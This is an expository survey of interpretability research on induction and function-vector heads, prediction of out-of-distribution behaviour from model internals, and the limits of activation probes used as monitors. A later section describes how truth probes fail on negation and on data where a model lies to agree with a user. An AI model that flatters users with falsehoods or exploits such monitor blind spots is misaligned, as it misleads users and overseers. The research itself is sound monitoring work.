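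Some induction heads in the large models did more than copy. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number depends on the combination. On similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. These examples show that induction heads can match by meaning, but they don't show how much of in-context learning the heads explain.

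### Heads that carry the task

In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the word "early" appears for the first time, so a model has no previous occurrence to copy from. It can complete the prompt if it has extracted the relation "opposite" from the examples. Function-vector heads carry such a summary of the task.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer. If the probability rises from 5% to 25%, for example, the score is 0.20.

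They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the others, the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. However, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that encode the task. To separate the effects, they removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

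Their main test was accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it much more. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, though the difference shrank with size. The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they use "in-context learning" to mean different things.

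Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Their ablations show that heads specialised in induction contribute little to few-shot accuracy in the larger models. Prefix matching may still contribute more, because the function-vector heads they kept may do some of it.

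In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. One had an ordinary design, another grew during training by duplicating layers, and the third applied some layers twice. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the advantage of later tokens. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. All three learned from the same text in the same order, so the difference must come from how they were built. Neither study tested models above 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds for today's much larger models.

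### When the earlier pattern is wrong

In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting "Potter" there while induction heads were forming, because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied this kind of error using wrongly labelled examples. For instance, a prompt might consistently label vegetables "sport" and end with "beet" for the model to label. Across 14 text-classification data sets, the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 65.5% after correctly labelled examples and 37.4% after consistently mislabelled ones. The model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, so its errors were not just random.

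The researchers looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. They scored each head by its attention on those labels minus its average attention per other class on the remaining labels. If there are three classes and the new input is a vegetable, a head that gives 60% of its attention to the labels of earlier vegetables and 10% to the other labels scores 0.60 − 0.10/2 = 0.55.

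Disabling the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and incorrect prompts on average, with little loss on correct ones. Disabling five random heads barely helped. Unlike random heads, the five heads also raised the score of the wrong label well above that of the right one. Halawi and colleagues had selected the five heads using a toy data set, so their role carried over to other tasks. The effect was less consistent when only half of the examples were mislabelled, with the gap shrinking by 15% on average but widening on some data sets.

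Larger-scale ablations also gave mixed results. Disabling all attention heads in GPT-J's later layers raised its accuracy on mislabelled prompts to 47.6%. The same intervention made no clear difference in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters; accuracy was 45.2% before and 44.4% after.

These heads correctly continue the pattern in the prompt, but the answer is wrong because the examples and the question follow different labelling rules. This is concept shift within a single text. If the user had meant to redefine the labels, the same answer would be right. In a similar case, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and found heads that carry over the "add one" step from the examples.

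### Runaway repetition

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over. A model generates text by adding each new token to its input, so each repetition gives the induction heads another example of the pattern to continue. If the chance of breaking out of a loop is 10% after each repetition, the loop lasts about ten repetitions on average. If the chance instead starts at 10% and halves with each repetition, the loop has an 81% probability of never ending.

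*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 theory by Wang and colleagues called "induction head toxicity". According to this theory, induction heads come to dominate the model's output and suppress other heads' contributions, so almost all the probability goes to the token that continues the loop. Wang and colleagues propose scaling down the induction heads as a remedy.

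Induction heads probably don't explain all repetition. The survey reports that *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found two separate mechanisms, only one of which is a form of in-context learning. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers containing induction heads with those containing neurons linked to repetition. The two sets of layers partly overlapped in Gemma-2B but didn't match strongly in the Pythia and LLaMA models tested.

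### What a high score shows

A high prefix-matching score shows that a head can find the continuation of an earlier pattern when the text contains no other cues. Ordinary text contains many, and other components may outweigh the head or use its output differently. The score therefore shows that the pattern is available to the model, but not that the model relies on it for a given input.

Heads with similar prefix-matching scores can have very different effects. In Kapl and colleagues' tests, the looped model and the ordinary model had similar scores at the end of training, but removing induction heads did more damage to the looped model. Olsson and colleagues found that removing one induction head in a small model had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing other induction heads.

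*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the highest-scoring head in each of eight small open models. The scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. They were not significantly related to how much the models gained from context (rank correlation 0.57, p = 0.14), but a relationship would be hard to detect in eight models with such similar scores. In Pythia-70M, copying depended on more than the top head. Removing that head lowered the study's copying measure by 1.41, while removing the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, lowered it by 2.16.

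To find out whether a model relies on induction heads for a particular input, an experimenter has to ablate them on that input, because an average over many texts can hide cases where the heads determine the answer and others where they have no effect. Heads with similar functions can substitute for each other, as shape and texture can in image classifiers, so the experimenter should also ablate them together. Replacing a head's output with an average output is usually safer than setting it to zero, which can disrupt later layers simply because they rarely receive such values.

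### Breaking an established repetition

None of these studies has run the following test. A prompt lists the status of hospital wards, and "Ward 3" is followed by "closed" in eight entries. A notice then states either that Ward 3 has reopened or, as a control, that Ward 5 has. The prompt ends with "Ward 3". The experimenter records ln(p(closed)/p(open)), which is positive if the model favours "closed". The experimenter does this first with the induction heads intact, then with their outputs replaced by averages from prompts without repeated entries. As a second control, the experimenter replaces the outputs of the same number of random heads in the same layers.

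Two models might give these invented results:

| Model and notice | Heads intact | Heads replaced | Contribution of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Ward 5 reopens | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 1, Ward 3 reopens | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Model 2, Ward 5 reopens | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2, Ward 3 reopens | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both models correctly favour "open" after the notice about Ward 3, and by the same margin. In model 1, the induction heads still push towards "closed" as strongly as before, but other components outweigh them. In model 2, the induction heads no longer affect the answer.

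This difference could matter in a longer list. If 30 entries raised the heads' contribution in model 1 from 3 to 5, its result would rise from −1 to 1, and the model would wrongly answer "closed". Model 2 would still answer "open" if its heads continued to have no effect after the notice. Varying the number of entries would test both predictions.

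## Predicting behaviour on unseen data from a model's internals

Ablating a head shows what it contributes on inputs already at hand, but someone deploying a model also wants to know how it will behave on new ones. In 2025, two research groups tested whether activations on familiar data can predict behaviour on unseen data. They seem to disagree about whether those activations must play a causal role in the model's answers to be predictive.

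### Bracket strings that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. Both use a running count, taken from left to right, that goes up by 1 for each opening bracket and down by 1 for each closing bracket. The counting rule accepts a string if the count ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the count never falls below zero, so that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to pair with.

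| String | Running count | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `()))()` | 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, −2 | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Accept | Reject | Shifted test only |

Half of the training strings pass both rules and half fail both, so a model can label them all correctly by following either rule. The rules disagree only on conflict strings such as `())(()`. Li and colleagues kept these out of training and used 1,000 of them to test which rule each model had learned. A model's score is the share of conflict strings it rejects, so a model that follows only the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows only the counting rule scores 0%.

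The models differed in the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), the random starting weights and the order of the training data. All of them correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds. On conflict strings, 66 models scored 0%, and 61 of these had a single layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three models rejected every conflict string.

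Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting, so neither rule is the simpler one for every network. Chance also affected the results, as it did for the BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data moved the score by more than 90 points in the most extreme case.

Li and colleagues argue that a model follows one rule or another, with little in between. This describes the one-layer models well, because their scores form two tight groups, but is less accurate for the three-layer models, whose scores vary widely.

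### A shortcut that appears only on unfamiliar strings

Eighteen of the one-layer models followed neither rule on conflict strings. They accepted strings that started with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. About 55% of the conflict strings start with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55%.

The 18 models can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings. It accepts every string that passes both rules, but also half of those that fail both, so its accuracy there would be 75%, whereas the models achieved 99% or more. They therefore treated familiar and unfamiliar strings differently. Someone who had correctly worked out how the models labelled the training strings would have made wrong predictions by assuming that they labelled unfamiliar strings the same way.

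Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut comes from a leftover circuit, a group of components that helped early in training and that the model later learned to suppress, but only on familiar strings. Two observations support this. All 18 models were trained without weight decay, which, according to earlier research, removes components a network no longer needs, and many one-layer models that ended up counting scored about 55% at some point during training. But the researchers inferred the circuit from behaviour and have not located it inside a model.

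### Heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues examined a model's attention heads to predict the model's rule without using conflict strings. The model gives its answer at a position just after the last bracket, so they recorded each head's attention from that position to every bracket in the string.

A bracket is a violation if the running count is below zero at that point. In `()))()`, the last four brackets are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if some attention threshold separates them from the other brackets, whether the violations receive more attention or less. Suppose a head's attention to the six brackets is 0.02, 0.03, 0.20, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.28. Any threshold between 0.03 and 0.20 separates the violations from the other two brackets, so the head tracks violations on this string. If the second bracket received 0.21 instead, no threshold would separate them. A head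 is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above 50% on conflict strings, but only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head. Finding one is therefore good evidence that a model favours the nesting rule, though its absence is weak evidence against this. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule.

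Depth and weight decay also predict the rule, and anyone who trains a model already knows these settings. The researchers therefore compared three predictors on held-out models. The figures are AUCs for ranking nesting models above the others (guessing gives 0.5).

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
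| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last column better tests whether looking inside a model helps. About a third of the randomly held-out models have one layer, and a predictor can easily improve its score by ranking these low. When all the test models share a depth and weight decay, only differences between individual models can help. The hierarchical head still has some predictive value in that case, but far less than the 96% figure suggests.

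The attention statistics are simple quantities, such as a head's largest attention weight or the share of its attention on the last tenth of the string. They contain no information about which brackets are violations, but they predicted the rule as well as the hierarchical heads did, so the prediction doesn't depend on the researchers' interpretation of the heads. The interpretation is still useful because the idea that a nesting model needs to detect violations suggests what to look for before anyone has tested a conflict string. A classifier based on attention statistics has to learn from other models whose behaviour on conflict strings is already known.

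### Models that form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differ essentially only in their random seeds. In training sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb, "does", is also the main clause's auxiliary, so moving either the first auxiliary or the main one gives the same question. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". Moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

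Of the 79 models, 59 had at least one head in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76% favoured the main auxiliary on the unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that favoured it, 85% had such a head.

These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, favoured the main auxiliary. Finding the head raises the estimated probability that a model favours the main auxiliary from 67% to 76%, and not finding it lowers that probability to about 40%. The difference is statistically significant, but the head is a much weaker predictor here than in the bracket models.

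One reason may be that the main auxiliary comes first in every familiar sentence. A head that always attends to the first auxiliary would pass the researchers' test as easily as one that finds the main clause. The two rules also give the same answers on these sentences.

### What happens when the heads are disabled

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a bracket model accept more conflict strings. Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes the attention patterns but leaves the rest of the network intact. The effect depended on the type of hierarchical head.

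A violation-detecting head always gives violations the most attention. A sign-matching head gives them the most attention only if the running count ends below zero, and otherwise attends to the brackets that are not violations. It therefore attends to the non-violations in every conflict string, because the count in those strings ends at zero.

After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads got worse at rejecting conflict strings, as expected. Models with sign-matching heads got better, even though having such a head is evidence that a model follows the nesting rule. Disabling one head at a time or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern had weaker effects in the same directions.

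This reversal depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on conflict strings, where about a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to attending to violations. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to lower the score for both types. The forecasts use the classification based on familiar strings, so the heads behind them conflict less with the causal evidence than the reversal suggests.

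We still need to explain how a head can indicate a rule while working against it. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay makes the heads more common. A side effect can be a good predictor without causing what it predicts. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers, but dyeing someone's hair would not change their tolerance.

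Ablating the attention patterns on familiar strings would have poorly predicted what happened on conflict strings. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). The correlation may be low partly because ablation hardly changed accuracy on familiar strings, which left little variation to compare. But an experimenter with only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns barely mattered. Li and colleagues think that backup components may compensate for the ablation on familiar strings and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

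In the question-forming models, disabling the heads changed the score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads in these models are useful for predicting which rule a model follows, although the model doesn't need them.

### Predicting whether a single answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made a different kind of prediction. They worked mainly with one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted whether each of its answers was correct. The model had five tasks:

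- naming the person who receives an object in a short story
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books

For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect how to solve it, such as using a different currency sign, adding typos or giving the characters Chinese names. These changes, which are mostly covariate shifts, lowered accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

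The method requires a known algorithm for the task, with at least one intermediate result that the researchers can find in the model's activations. They call this result a causal variable. In the story task, a typical prompt says that Anna and Ben were working at a museum and Ben decided to give a key to someone. The answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. The algorithm works out whether this name came first or second in the opening sentence, then outputs the name in that position. The causal variable is the position, which is "first" here.

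Counterfactual simulation then works as follows:

1. The researchers take familiar prompts that the model answers correctly and search for directions in its activations that carry the position. They have found them when copying the values along these directions from one prompt to another changes the answer as the algorithm implies. For example, suppose Carla and David are at work and Carla gives something away, so that the answer is David. Copying "first" from the prompt about Anna and Ben should change the answer to Carla.
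2. They run the model on a new prompt, in which Li Bai and Du Fu are at work and Du Fu gives something away. The model answers "Li Bai", which implies that the position is "first". They record the activations along the same directions.
3. They copy these activations into the prompt about Carla and David and check whether the answer changes from David to Carla.
4. They repeat this with other familiar prompts. If the model gives the expected answer in 9 cases out of 10, the new prompt scores 0.9, and "Li Bai" is probably correct. A score of 0.5 would be a warning.

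The reasoning is that a model usually gets a new prompt right if it solves it the same way as the familiar ones. If the Chinese names disrupt that process, the recorded activations will not clearly encode "first", and the familiar prompts will more often keep their original answers.

The method should miss errors in which the model follows its usual steps but gets a wrong intermediate result. If the model mistakenly answers "Du Fu" and its activations clearly encode "second", copying those activations into other prompts will reliably produce the second name, so the wrong answer gets a high score. Huang and colleagues can also take the expected position from the new prompt. This would expose the error, but it requires already knowing the right answer.

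Their other method, value probing, trains a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read "first" or "second" from the same directions, then uses the classifier's certainty as the score. A certainty of 98% suggests that the model's answer is right, while 55% suggests that the activations lie near the boundary between the two values. Value probing copies nothing between prompts and needs much less computation than counterfactual simulation, which has to run the model again for every familiar prompt it uses.

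### How well the predictions held up

Half of the answers in each test set were correct and half were wrong. The table compares the two new methods with older ones on seven of the ten shifts. The confidence column gives results for the best of four ways of calculating the model's confidence, and the next column gives results for a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt.

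| Shift | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Stories: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Cities: different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| Cities: different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| Exam questions: distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
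| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% in AUC over earlier baselines. Its average gain over the better of the two older methods on each shift is smaller, about 8 points. But that comparison favours the older methods, since nobody would know in advance which of them would do better.

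Counterfactual simulation outperforms the correctness probe mainly after a distribution shift. On familiar price questions, the probe had the higher AUC (0.955 versus 0.907), but it did little better than guessing once the currency sign changed.

The city task shows the difference most clearly. The prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city elsewhere. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The AUC of the model's confidence fell from 0.903 with the Vietnamese examples to 0.693 with the Surinamese ones, while the AUC of counterfactual simulation was nearly the same, at 0.932 and 0.931. So confidence was less informative when the model made more errors, which is when people need it most.

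The weakest results came from tasks whose algorithm is only partly known. For longer Harry Potter passages, the model's confidence in its answer predicted correctness better than counterfactual simulation did. Confidence was also slightly better on familiar exam questions (0.810 against 0.785). Value probing did even worse on some tasks, with an AUC of only 0.603 on familiar questions about cities.

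The method needs a known algorithm, which limits it more than the average gain suggests. Researchers have a complete algorithm for the story and price tasks, but a few lines of code could then compute the right answer, so nobody would need to predict whether the model had found it. For exam questions, researchers know only how the model selects one of the listed options, a step that is the same for law and algebra and includes nothing specific to either subject. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on prior knowledge of the task. They hope automated tools will propose algorithms, and argue that partial knowledge is already useful. The exam results support that argument only modestly, with a gain of 0.04 over confidence when the prompt contained a distracting option.

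### Whether the evidence has to be causal

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its outputs can be reliable predictors of its behaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict a model's behaviour even if removing it has no effect or the opposite effect. These conclusions conflict less than they seem because they concern different predictions.

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
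|---|---|---|
| What they predict | Which rule a model follows | Whether a single answer is correct |
| What they compare | Many models trained on one task | Many prompts given to one model |
| Evidence | Attention patterns on familiar data | Activations that change the answer when copied |
| Knowledge required | The candidate rules, or the behaviour of similar models | An algorithm for the task |

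The presence of a hierarchical head can help distinguish a nesting model from a counting model, but it can't show which of the nesting model's answers are wrong, because the head is there for all of them. Any lasting trace of what a model learned in training can help tell models apart, even if the model no longer uses it. To judge single answers, researchers need something that varies from prompt to prompt along with the model's success. Activations that help produce the answer are obvious candidates.

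Huang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that, within one model, activations with a causal role on familiar prompts predicted correctness better after a shift than the other activations they tested. Their broader conclusion does not hold universally. Disabling the predictive heads in the question-forming models made almost no difference to the models' behaviour, so a causal role is not necessary for prediction. It is not sufficient either. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer when copied but predicted correctness poorly. They attribute this to the model computing these intermediate results easily whether its final answer is right or wrong.

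The studies also used different kinds of shift. The algorithm remains valid under Huang and colleagues' shifts, so a model that keeps using it is usually right. On conflict strings, a model that keeps counting always gives the wrong answer under the nesting rule.

Counterfactual simulation could therefore fail on the bracket task. Suppose researchers find a single causal variable in a counting model, which represents whether the string is acceptable. Copying it works on every familiar string, because both rules give it the same value there. On `())(()`, the model computes the variable as usual, so its answer gets a high score even though it is wrong under the nesting rule. The researchers could avoid this by looking separately for the two parts of the nesting rule, the final count and whether the count ever falls below zero. They could distinguish these using familiar strings, since `(((())`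 ends at 2 without ever falling below zero. But they would have to think of the nesting rule first. Li and colleagues already knew the nesting rule was a candidate when they defined their hierarchical heads.

### Tests on larger models

Training hundreds of copies of a leading language model to see which attention patterns go with which behaviour is impractical, so researchers using Li and colleagues' approach on such a model would have to assume that patterns found in other models go with the same behaviour in the new one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines when such findings carry over. Trott followed previous-token heads through nine training runs at each of four model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions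 in the network varied more. Researchers would therefore have to identify a head by what it does, since its location in one model is a poor guide to its location in another. Previous-token heads are also among the simplest known, so findings about more specialised heads may carry over less well.

Attention patterns contain information about correctness in larger models. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier can distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones using only attention patterns, even when the context includes irrelevant information. This result alone doesn't show that attention patterns would still predict correctness under distribution shift.

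*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to models that judge whether a program is correct. It copies the model's internal state for one program into 16 fixed examples and measures how the model's verdicts on those examples change. It separates predicting whether the program is correct from predicting whether the model's verdict is correct. The distinction matters because activations can completely control a verdict even if the verdict is wrong.

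Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations of it by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. In this broader test, agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The result concerns general-purpose tools rather than methods built around a known algorithm, but any claim for those methods needs the same comparison between using the model's internals and reading only what it wrote.

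*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition running in 2026 that tests such predictions on difficult mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as renamed variables, irrelevant information or typos. They have to predict whether the model will still solve the problem after the change. For each problem, the organisers write a short program that produces new versions with their correct answers. The models come from the best entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems.

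Such changes can lower even strong models' accuracy. Among the organisers' examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on another fell from 60% to 30% after typos were added. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such drops occur.

The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's activations was right in up to 58.4% of cases (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right in up to 69.2% (±10.1 points). The ranges overlap, but nothing in these results suggests that the probe adds anything to the confidence signals.

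Entrants may use a model's weights and activations, as well as output probabilities and other statistics that don't require access to its internals. A high score will therefore be evidence for interpretability only if it beats the best score achieved using outputs alone. The planned test set has 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. Even if these cases were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give each entry's score a margin of error of 8.8 percentage points, and cases that share a problem or a model are not independent. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December.

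## Why probes and other internal monitors make the same assumption

A probe on a model's activations could warn people when the model goes wrong on new data, for instance by flagging false statements or harmful requests. But a probe is itself a model fitted to labelled examples, and several directions in the activations may separate those examples equally well. Training picks one, and held-out examples from the same source can't show whether it tracks the property the probe is meant to detect or something that happened to accompany that property. The monitored model's own predictions already depend on a uniformity assumption. Relying on the probe after a shift therefore adds a second assumption, that the activations still relate to the property as they did in the probe's training data.

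The assumption that test data resemble training data matters more for monitoring than for the work that made probes popular. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue the information that activations contain. A probe used for this only has to work on data like its training data, but a monitor has to work on data that nobody has labelled.

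The argument shows only that a probe can fail. A real probe fails only if several directions fit its training data and training selects a wrong one, or if the shift changes the activations.

### A truth probe that gets negated sentences backwards

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. They then tested the same probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the AUC was close to 0, which means the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

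The reversal happens because the probe can track a second property, whether the city lies in the named country. In statements without "not", this property always matches truth, so a probe trained only on such statements can't distinguish the two. A negated statement is true exactly when the city does not lie in the named country, so a probe that tracks location labels true statements false and false statements true.

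Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation between true and false statements lay along a direction that reverses with negation, and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the first direction accounted for about 38% and the second for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the second accounted for more than the first. The early probes evidently learned the stronger of two signals that fitted their training data equally well.

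Probes may also pick up the wording of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by training a classifier on the words alone and testing it on the same transfers as published truth probes. On most truth data sets its accuracy was close to 50%, so wording doesn't explain the probes' success there. But when trained on statements that one number is larger than another, the classifier got 0% on statements that one number is smaller than another, because any pair of numbers that makes the first kind true makes the second kind false. Published accuracies for activation probes on this transfer are 7% and 55%.

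### Do truth probes carry over to new kinds of data?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of shifts on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than guessing (AUCs of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie.

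The second kind of lying is a concept shift for the probe. A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 on it because the labels are reversed. The failure on flattering answers is more worrying for a monitor, because those labels still separate what the model had taken to be true from what it said to please the user.

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the data sets, it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on one data set miss it. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, seem to find the opposite. They trained probes on seven data sets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes trained on six of the data sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

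The difference comes mainly from what the mixed training data contained. Ying and colleagues' mixture included labelled examples of both kinds of lying. When Azizian and colleagues also included the target task, their probe did only slightly worse than one trained on that task alone. So one probe can cover many domains if it is trained on labelled examples from each, but neither result shows that it will cover a domain missing from its training data.

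Adding the weights of the separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on the mixture, which suggests that the joint probe largely combines separate directions. Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why pushing activations along their general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while pushing them along most of the specialised directions helped.

More variety in the training data can still help. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one data set lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 data sets generalized well. The monitored model also matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

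Both groups also asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. Azizian and colleagues used the ordinary cosine and found a moderate correlation of 0.59. Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.0001 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, as if the probes were near opposites. The weighted similarity is 0.995, because the activations hardly vary along the axis on which the probes disagree. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, computing it requires a probe trained on the new data, and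 therefore labels for them, so it explains a failure but can't warn of one.

Updating the monitored model can also change these relationships. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected flattering answers with an AUC of 0.74 in both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models before the models were trained as chat assistants. After that training, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.62.

### When the activations lose the information

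In all these tests, the probe was trained on one data set and tested on another, so a failure could come from the probe or the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training new probes on the shifted data. If the activations still distinguish true from false in some other way, a new probe will detect that difference.

One study tested probes on statements altered with typos, stray punctuation, negation, odd word order and translation into French or Spanish. It measured how unfamiliar each altered statement was to the model by perplexity, which is 20 if the model gives each token a probability of 1/20. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with AUCs of at least 0.96, but these fell as perplexity rose, even though each probe had trained on statements altered in the same way. The same happened across four model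 families and four data sets, and on exam questions that the model had answered correctly.

In these cases, choosing a better direction would not fix the probe. Its poor performance may even accurately reflect the model, which was also losing the ability to judge the statements. When the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true or false, its answers got worse faster than the probes did.

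### Sparse autoencoders as a better starting point

If a probe fails because it picks the wrong direction, restricting it to meaningful directions might help. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features, called latents, and reconstructs the activations from the few that are active at a time. One that researchers often use on the language model Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 latents, about 114 of which are active on a typical token. Many latents respond to a recognisable theme, so a probe that uses only a few of them might avoid accidental cues.

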